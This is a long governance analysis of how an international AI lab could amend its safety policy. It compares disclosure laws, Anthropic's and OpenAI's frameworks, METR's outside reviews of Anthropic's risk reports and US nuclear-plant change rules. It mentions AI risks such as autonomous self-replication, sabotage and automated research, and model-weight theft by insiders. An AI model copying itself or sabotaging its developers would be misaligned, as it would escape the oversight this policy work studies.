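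Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California makes developers publish information about their models, while the EU's AI Act requires disclosure directly to regulators. Regulators can see details that would be dangerous to publish, and they have staff whose job is to read them. But the public sees less under this approach, so it depends on the regulator to object. A multinational lab would probably need to do both, giving its member governments a full explanation and everyone else a shorter one.

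New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, groups it with the California and EU laws as regulation that builds on the companies' own frameworks. This gives companies some influence over the law, since a legislature that requires developers to follow their own policies lets them decide how strict those policies are.

A multinational lab might fall outside all three laws if its founders gave it as much independence as CERN has. They would then have to put any duty to publish changes into the founding agreement.

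### Promises outside the legal document

Companies can also keep their strictest promises outside the legal duty. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it names a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its official framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 compliance separate.

OpenAI's legal and voluntary documents overlap a good deal. The legal one repeats the Critical threshold for cyber capability almost word for word, under the name Tier 3. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. But the promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the voluntary document. In the legal one, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, and says it may approve continued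 development where it judges the risk acceptable.

If OpenAI deleted the promise to halt, it could argue that it had edited a voluntary document and owed California no justification. The Attorney General might answer that OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and that the legal one refers readers to the other for details of how the company governs deployment. Either side could win. OpenAI might well publish its reasons anyway, as Anthropic did for its 2026 rewrite, but a company under pressure might choose not to.

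The founders of a multinational lab could close this gap by applying the amendment procedure to every safety promise the lab makes in any document. Karnofsky's argument helps explain the drawback. If every published goal becomes hard to withdraw, a sensible director will publish only easy ones. A company that can put an ambitious goal in a voluntary document, and later admit that it missed, may aim higher. A reasonable compromise would be to let the lab label some statements as goals, but not any threshold or required safeguard.

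### Whether publishing reasons restrains anyone

Karnofsky gives one piece of direct evidence that having to publish reasons influences a lab's decisions. When Anthropic activated its stronger protections in 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Since then, he says, staff considering an exemption or a change to the filters have often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update. Publication should have this effect, and here it extends to small decisions that no board would see. But this is one insider's recollection, and he doesn't identify a change that Anthropic dropped for this reason.

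A lab can publish reasons that contain very little detail. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of the most important lines in its policy. On its updates page, it explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Nobody could judge the change on its merits from that explanation. A duty to publish reasons needs to require some minimum content, such as which current models the old rule would have covered and the new one would not.

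Regular reporting seems to be better at exposing mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and that outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. One setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts with another model. That search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

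Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Its policy committed it to reporting such lapses, and it did so even when the result was embarrassing. That counts in favour of trusting a lab's leadership with a duty to publish. Still, a lab can report only the problems it has noticed, and Anthropic had missed this one completely in its February report because it had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

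Publishing reasons might restrain the director of a multinational lab more than it restrains a company, because the lab's member governments could dismiss the director. When a company publishes a poor reason, customers and journalists may complain, but they can't dismiss the chief executive. How much more publication would restrain a director depends on how votes are divided among the governments. If one country held a majority and approved of loosening the policy, the others could do little more than complain.

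### Outside reviewers

An independent reviewer can notice what the lab has missed, and METR has tested this on Anthropic more than once. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted copy, then sent a revised version during the review.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared two months later. In that section, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because its models scored too well on them, so the argument rested mainly on a survey in which 16 staff members judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements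 to the tools around it.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen noes and one missing answer.

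The miscount mattered less than the design of the survey. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so sixteen noes would have been consistent with a 40% chance that the model could do the job. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that their answers would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic ran the survey under its old, more rigid policy, which is the kind of setting in which Karnofsky said he felt pressure, but that doesn't prove that pressure changed anyone's answer.

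METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company on this evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question, and prepared a second version of the review on that assumption.

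This is a good result for outside review, because a small team found a factual error and a weak argument that Anthropic's internal checks had missed. But the review came too late to affect the release, since the public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR began work on 6 March. When METR sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April, the company already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR also didn't examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later found the gap in its filters.

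Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not do so or ask for any redactions. METR says it wants to move to reviews that a developer can't veto. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that formal reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. The policy requires such a review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has made significant redactions to the public report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one at any time. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

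All these reviews assess Anthropic's reports on its models. The policy does not ask a reviewer to assess amendments to the policy itself, or the published reasons for loosening it. A multinational lab could easily add such a review by sending a proposed amendment to a standing group of reviewers a few weeks before it took effect, and publishing their opinion next to its own reasons. The leadership would still make the decision, but the governments would not have to rely on the director's word alone.

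### When staff talk to reviewers

METR learned of the missing survey answer from Anthropic. Reviewers nearly always depend on what a lab's people are willing and allowed to say, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how that can go wrong.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few specifics.

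The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

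Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A frontier lab has secrets that would be dangerous to leak, and a researcher who thinks a disclosure is harmless may be mistaken. But even if OpenAI was justified, its leadership decided what counted as improper contact with the company's outside investigator, and other employees now have a reason to tell reviewers less.

This would matter more in a multinational lab whose leadership could amend the safety policy, because the member governments would rely on staff and reviewers to tell them when the published reasons were misleading. SB 53 already extends protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also shows its unredacted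 risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

None of this would clearly settle a case like OpenAI's, in which the employer says it dismissed someone for handling secrets carelessly. The founding agreement could give named safety staff the right to answer an official reviewer's questions, and require reviewers to hold the same security clearance as the staff. It could also send any dismissal over such a conversation to a panel that the member governments appoint, since the director would be a party to the dispute.

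## The case for tightening freely and loosening only with approval

An asymmetric rule would let management tighten the safety policy immediately on its own authority, but loosen it only with the member governments' consent. A director who discovers that a safeguard is failing should be able to strengthen it without waiting for nine governments to agree, but should not be able to weaken a safeguard and explain afterwards.

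The argument for requiring approval only to loosen safeguards is that a mistake in loosening them is harder to undo. Suppose the lab drops its misuse protections for a class of models because it believes they can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and it is wrong. Restoring the protections a month later does nothing for people who have already died, and if somebody has copied the weights in the meantime, the lab can't restore the protections on those copies. If the lab instead locks down a harmless model, researchers wait and the lab loses money until someone lifts the restriction.

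Delay can do harm. A model that finds unknown flaws in browsers can help the people who fix browsers, so holding it back leaves some flaws unfixed for longer. A lab with rivals outside its membership might also permanently lose its lead. But these losses mostly build up over weeks and months, which gives people a chance to notice them, whereas one misuse of an unprotected model could cause a disaster.

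### How American nuclear plants change their own safety plans

The closest working model is in US nuclear regulation. A plant's operator writes the security and emergency plans, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations sets out who may change the plans after that.

Paragraph (p) covers plans for physical security, guard training and cybersecurity, and the main parts of the plan for responding to an attack. An operator may change these plans without approval if the change does not make them less effective. The operator must describe the change to the NRC within two months and keep a record of it for three years. If a change would make a plan less effective, the operator must first get approval by applying for a licence amendment. So an operator could add a guard post and report it afterwards, but it couldn't remove one without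 approval unless the plan worked just as well without it.

Paragraph (q), on emergency plans, is more demanding. The operator must write an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets federal standards. It must report the change to the NRC, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days after the change takes effect. If the change would reduce effectiveness, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, give its reason, and explain why the weaker plan would still meet the standards. A plant therefore has two levels of protection, the plan its operator has promised to follow and the federal minimum below it.

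The founding agreement of a multinational lab could set a safety minimum that no ordinary vote could lower, with the safety policy set above it. It also seems right to put the burden of proof on the operator, which would have to ask for approval if it couldn't show that its change was harmless. California's SB 53 is much weaker here because it lets the developer judge whether a change is harmless.

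The two paragraphs differ on mixed changes, which strengthen some parts of a plan and weaken others. For an emergency plan, a reduction in effectiveness means any change that reduces the operator's ability to perform "an emergency planning function", so a change that weakens one function counts as a reduction even if it improves three others. The security rule refers to the effectiveness of the plan as a whole, which seems to let an operator trade a weaker fence for better cameras. The emergency-plan version would probably be safer for an AI lab, because a lab could easily claim that better monitoring makes up for looser access controls, and a government would find that claim hard to check. However, more mixed changes would go to a vote.

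In March 2026, the NRC published a new framework for licensing reactors, and the eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* repeats the same asymmetric rules for security and emergency plans. For quality assurance programmes, it also lists changes that never count as a reduction, such as adopting a newer standard that the NRC has approved or deleting text that duplicates other documents. A similar list would spare a council of governments many pointless votes. But if an operator asks to reduce its quality commitments and the NRC does not reply within 60 days, the change counts as accepted. That would be a bad rule for AI thresholds, because council members who were busy or quietly favoured a loosening could let it through by doing nothing.

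### Screening other changes

For most other changes, such as replacing a pump or rewriting a procedure, operators use the screening test in section 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). The operator starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how the plant works and why accidents would stay within limits. If the change requires amending the technical specifications, which are the binding operating limits in the licence, the operator needs the NRC's approval. Otherwise, it checks the change against eight criteria and must apply for approval if the change meets any of them.

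Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the severity of the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could cause a type of accident the report did not consider or a malfunction with a new result. The seventh applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The eighth applies if the operator departs from the method of analysis it used to show that the plant was safe.

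If a change meets none of these, the operator can go ahead. It keeps a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need approval, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The criterion on barrier limits, as worded, requires approval to change a limit in either direction, possibly because so many other calculations depend on it. A lab's founders might want a similar exception to free tightening for a few basic definitions. For example, if every evaluation used the same definition of a "novice", even a well-meant tightening by the director could make old and new results impossible to compare.

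Much of the rest would be hard to transfer to AI. Nuclear engineers can compare a change with accidents they have already analysed, in a machine that stays roughly the same for decades. An AI lab builds a new model every few months, and many of these models would create the possibility of a new type of accident. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a given model would contribute to a disaster, so "more than minimal" would be largely a matter of judgement.

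Operators may also have to break a rule to keep people safe. Section 50.54 allows an operator to depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously protect them as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the step first, but the NRC does not have to. An AI lab could similarly authorise its duty staff to cut off a model, even if that meant breaking a commitment to maintain access for outside testers.

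### When operators and the regulator disagree

Operators classify their own changes, and the NRC learns of many of them only afterwards. This has led to disagreements, including one about emergency action levels, the readings and events at which a plant's staff must declare an emergency. These levels are an emergency plan's closest equivalent to a capability threshold. The NRC wrote in a rulemaking notice that operators had generally revised the levels without asking for approval, after deciding that the plan would be no less effective. Paragraph (q) allowed this, but another part of the regulations required the NRC to approve the levels, so both sides had a rule supporting their position.

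In 2009, the NRC issued a notice clarifying what "decrease in effectiveness" meant and requiring operators to request licence amendments for changes that would cause one. The NRC (2011) later revised its emergency planning requirements, and the regulations now define the term.

The screening test had a similar history. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the commissioners to consult on new guidance, partly because industry practice differed in some areas from what NRC staff expected. At the time, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A staff paper by the NRC (1999) describes a proposal to drop that term and allow minimal increases in risk. The NRC (1999) published the final rule that October, more than two and a half years after Thompson's paper.

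These were disagreements about what the rules meant, and they don't show that operators were passing off loosenings as improvements. The law firm Morgan Lewis counts 71 escalated enforcement actions by the NRC in 2025, but that figure covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how often operators misclassify a change. The history suggests that a phrase like "less effective" needs interpretation even in a mature industry with a specialist regulator. A multinational lab would need someone other than the director to rule on doubtful cases, and AI changes can be much harder to classify than changes to a nuclear plant.

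The NRC has also considered dropping prior approval for emergency plans. Its *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* outlines a version of the rule that would let operators make all changes themselves, provided they report them within 30 days and keep the paperwork for the life of the plant so that inspectors can check it. This is close to letting a lab's leadership amend its policy and publish the reasons, but the regulations still require approval.

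### The approver can loosen too

An asymmetric rule restrains the people who run the plant or the lab but not the body that gives the approval, and in the US that body is now loosening its own standards.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In June 2026, the NRC proposed security rules that it expects to save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate (NRC, 2026). It says the rules would still give reasonable assurance of safety and security, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that they would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists.

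A week later, the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". On 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final versions of the two rules for January and February 2027.

Some of these changes may be sensible, since old rules can be stricter than the risk justifies. But an operator that could never have weakened its security plan alone may soon be able to, because the regulator has changed its requirements. The member governments of an AI lab could also loosen the lab's requirements, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that at least one of them might want to. How well the asymmetric rule works therefore depends on the voting rule those governments use to change the requirements.

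A member could also use emergency powers to get around the vote. Section 50.54 lets an operator depart from its licence in a national security emergency, which the president can establish by order. A similar clause in a multinational lab's founding agreement would let one member suspend the rules for everyone, so the founders would be wise to leave it out or to require agreement from several governments to invoke it.

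### A policy in layers

The founders could also divide the policy by subject. The founding agreement would state the lab's purposes and how much risk the members will tolerate. An annex would set the thresholds and required safeguards, and the members could change it by vote without renegotiating the agreement. Many treaties allow this for technical details. The lab's scientists would control the documents that describe the tests. US nuclear rules have a roughly similar structure, although the NRC did not design them for this purpose.

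| Part of the lab's rules | What it would contain | Who could change it | Rough nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | Purposes and tolerable risk | Member governments, by amending the treaty | Federal safety standards |
| Annex | Thresholds and required safeguards | Management to tighten, members' vote to loosen | Technical specifications, security and emergency plans |
| Technical documents | Test methods | The lab's scientists, who keep a written record | Procedures and analyses that operators screen themselves |

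Under this arrangement, ministers would decide how many deaths are worth risking and leave arguments about benchmarks to scientists. The definition of tolerable risk would be the hardest part to write. A phrase such as "acceptable risk" would be too vague to settle anything, but it would be hard to check whether an actual model met a precise limit, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster each year.

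The rules should also limit changes to the tests in the technical documents, because a threshold in the annex has little force if scientists can replace the test behind it with one that no model ever triggers. The nuclear criterion on methods is a useful precedent. Under the eCFR text, an operator may change an element of an approved method without NRC approval only if the new results are "conservative or essentially the same". It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

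An AI lab could apply the same idea when it replaces an outdated hacking test. Its scientists would run the old and new tests on the same set of past models. If the new test flagged every model the old one flagged, they could adopt it and file the results. Otherwise, the change would need the members' approval. This check would catch an obviously weaker test, though it couldn't prove that the new test would flag a future model with different abilities.

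The NRC's licensing proposal would let operators make changes to their methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty in them (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). TRTR's *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods* describes this as a shift to evaluations led by the operators. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be for governments to approve how scientists validate tests, but not the individual tests. That suits a field where a benchmark can stop being useful within months. But the NRC's plan is still a proposal, so nobody knows whether operators would use this freedom well.

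### Why a director might hesitate to tighten

People are more careful about steps they can't take back. If management can add a safeguard in a day but needs approval from six governments to remove it, a director may decide not to add it.

The nuclear rules for emergency plans create this problem. Section 50.54 of the eCFR defines an emergency plan as the version the NRC originally approved plus all later changes, including those the operator made without approval. An operator that voluntarily improves its plan therefore raises the standard for its next change, and it will probably need approval if it later wants to drop the improvement.

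Whether a tightening is worth making can depend on how quickly the lab can reverse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tightening has an expected benefit of 10, in whatever units the lab uses to weigh safety against delay. There is a 0.4 chance that it is a mistake, and a mistaken tightening does 5 units of harm a month until the lab reverses it. If governments take six months to approve the reversal, the expected harm is 0.4 × 5 × 6 = 12, which is more than the benefit, so a sensible director would leave the rule alone. If reversal takes one month, the expected harm is only 2, and the tightening is clearly worth making. The expected harm equals the benefit when reversal takes five months.

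This calculation assumes that the lab spots the mistake immediately. If the lab takes two months to notice, the expected cost rises by 4 in both cases, to 16 and 6.

The director may also give the benefit less weight than the public would, because most of the people a safeguard protects are outside the lab, while the lab bears much of the burden of delay. A director who counted only 3 of the 10 units of benefit would reject any tightening that took more than a month and a half to undo, even if the lab noticed the mistake immediately. An asymmetric rule with slow approval could therefore leave the lab with weaker safeguards than a rule that let management both tighten and loosen them freely.

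A director can avoid some of this by holding back a single model without amending the policy. That is easy to reverse and will often be enough when time is short, but the old rule would still apply to the next model.

### Tightening on a trial basis

One option is to measure every change against the last version governments approved. The director could then withdraw a recent tightening at any time, because this would only restore the approved text. The nuclear rules for quality assurance seem to work this way, since they compare a change with the commitments the NRC has accepted. But this would let a director introduce a safeguard with great publicity and remove it as soon as it blocked a valuable model.

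Provisional tightening is a compromise in which management's change would take effect at once but lapse after, say, three months unless the members confirmed it. If they confirmed it, removing it would need their approval, like any other loosening. In the example above, the expected loss from a mistake would be at most 0.4 × 5 × 3 = 6, so the director would have good reason to act.

Nuclear regulation already includes some restrictions that expire. After a reactor accident, the NRC can order an operator to clean up, but the order lasts at most a year and each renewal at most six months, so the NRC has to keep deciding that the order is still necessary.

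The weakness of a lapse clause is that it loosens the policy when nobody acts. If confirming a provisional tightening required two thirds of the vote, as major decisions do under Forethought's draft treaty, the US could undo any provisional tightening by withholding its 52%, in the same way that it could already block changes.

A director who expected a tightening to lapse early would have less reason to try one. If the benefit of 10 were spread evenly over a year, a tightening that lapsed after three months would bring only 2.5, against an expected loss of 6.

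Expiry dates can also end up on protections that were meant to be permanent. In January 2026, the NRC (2026) removed one change from a wider package of expiry dates because some of the public comments on it were "significant and adverse". The change gives the NRC's requirement on aircraft impacts a conditional expiry date. The NRC reissued it on 8 April, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline, so the objections delayed it by about three months.

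The founders could make it easier to confirm a provisional tightening than to make other decisions. If any three of the nine founding governments could extend the tightening, the US could not end it by staying silent. But three cautious governments could then keep a damaging mistake in force, so the agreement might allow them only one extension before a full vote.

The lapse could also depend on evidence instead of a date. If federal emergency officials find deficiencies in the preparations around certain new nuclear plants, section 50.54 lets the plant run at no more than 5% of its rated power, and only if the NRC is satisfied with the plant's own preparations. The limit ends 30 days after the officials report that the deficiencies have been corrected, unless the NRC finds that preparations are still inadequate. An AI lab that restricted a model because of a particular jailbreak could lift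 the restriction 30 days after outside reviewers confirmed the fix, unless the members objected. This works for a definite fault, but it helps much less when the director tightened a threshold out of a general worry about what the next model might do, because it may be impossible to say in advance what evidence would resolve that worry.

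## Do developers loosen their rules when the rules begin to bind? Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has several times loosened a safety rule shortly before the rule would have burdened it, or just after breaking it. It has also added outside checks on its own work, and in November 2026 it delayed training a model even though its policy did not require it to. For a multinational lab, it matters whether member governments would have been right to block the loosenings or would only have delayed sensible corrections.

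Anthropic is the obvious company to study because it published the first policy of this kind, in September 2023, and keeps a public log of its revisions. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. The log is limited evidence because Anthropic writes it and supplies all the reasons for the changes. It omits changes that staff proposed and the board refused, and expensive rules that the company decided to keep.

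| Version | In force from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Weaker consequences for autonomous replication, longer gap between tests, new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders outside the security standard | Loosening |
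| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No implied promise to pause, new risk reports and public safety goals | Mixed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mixed |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Tightening |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold, fewer staff guaranteed an unredacted risk report, duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

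Seven of the eight revisions loosened something. If Anthropic had been a multinational lab whose management could tighten the rules on its own but not loosen them, at least part of each of those seven revisions would have needed the governments' approval.

### The first year's broken rules

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that crossed it would have needed the next level of safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. In October 2024, the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation of the safeguards, but would no longer require them. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities justified ASL-3.

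This account of a first guess that turned out too strict is believable. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. That threshold later became the most important in the policy.

The changes to testing are more revealing, because Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several tries and keeping the best answer. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between a model that passes and one that would be dangerous after further scaling.

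In three of these four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy. It doubled the interval to six months, clarified the wording on replacing tasks, and dropped the fixed buffer in favour of informal estimates. In the fourth case, it began tracking the gaps in its technique.

Doubling the testing interval after missing a deadline by three days looks bad. Anthropic said the shorter interval made its teams spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them, which may well be true. The change also loosened the rule less than it seems to, because a fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered a new round of tests. The change to the buffer is easier to defend, since Anthropic did not know how to establish one with any confidence.

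The same revision ended the use of tests fixed in advance, and with it the idea of board pre-approval. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but the company itself judges whether they have met it.

Member governments would have had little reason to refuse most of these changes. A council might usefully have questioned only the response to the missed deadline, by asking why Anthropic chose six months rather than four.

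### Two promises that were about to fall due

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to activate ASL-3 for the first time. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the tests for ASL-4 would have been due at about the same time. On 31 March it dropped this promise, arguing that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

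On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated the standard eight days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

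Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not affect the risk much. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because one thief is enough to put the weights where anyone can copy them. A spy would probably give the weights to a government rather than the public, so for this threat, omitting the other insiders may be more worrying than omitting spies.

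Nothing public shows that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. But if its security did fall short in mid-May, it had to delay a major release, miss its own requirement or change the requirement. People facing that choice are badly placed to judge whether a footnote is minor. Founders who wanted a multinational lab's leaders to control the policy could still bar them from loosening any standard in the three months before the lab first has to meet it.

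### The promise to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed from version 3.0 a sentence that many readers had taken as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

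The new policy also turned RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model's weights, from one of the company's own future commitments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the policy. The omission of cyber looks worse since OpenAI's experience with Astra. Even in August, thezvi found it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, while accepting that one could argue they were not catastrophic enough on their own.

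Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if it paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

So no model had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and breaking its commitments, but one of its thresholds was very close. Under the old policy, if a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely, the company had to write another kind of affirmative case, identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly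 difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case that came with it. The new policy had a single threshold for automated research, which matched Anthropic's earlier measure of the next higher level.

In Anthropic's favour, it was already doing much of the work that the old rule would have required, and the rewrite mainly removed the obligation to do it. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below the threshold.

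### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were at first rather negative. They thought that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have moved others to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

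They became more positive on a closer look because Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. It would also now explain its decisions about models it used only internally, which no other frontier company did in a structured way. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that a footnote had always made its commitments conditional on what rivals did.

In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but rely on the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else in return. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments nobody would follow. They also thought Anthropic could have offered more, such as minimum staffing for its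 safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

This is a sensible judgement about a company, but it rests partly on low expectations. If well-informed readers discounted a promise because they expected the company to abandon it under pressure, and the company then did so, governments have a reason to want such promises placed outside the lab's control.

A multinational lab could also consult its member governments, an option Anthropic lacked. A director who had to tell nine governments that the safeguards would not be ready in time would send much the same signal as a pause. The governments could then relax the rule, pay for better safeguards, or negotiate with the countries where rival labs are based.

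The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thought the new policy would have some influence on what Anthropic did, but that its basic design principle was flexibility.

Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document", and that one company cannot make the whole industry safe by binding itself. Both points are fair, but GovAI notes that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Parliaments deciding whether to join a multinational lab would similarly rely on its safety policy, so the founding agreement should state which promises the lab can withdraw, and how.

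### Moving the line on automated research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other threshold. The company worries that automation could speed up AI research and bring on every other threat before anyone is ready.

| From | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | At the lower level, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; at the higher level, one that can dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI |
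| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI |

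On its policy page, Anthropic described the April update as minor and said it did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it conceded that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) measured the speed-up against an imagined present in which AI contributed little to research, instead of a fixed period of history. It also required Anthropic to find it plausible that automation explained a substantial part of the speed-up, which made the threshold harder to cross.

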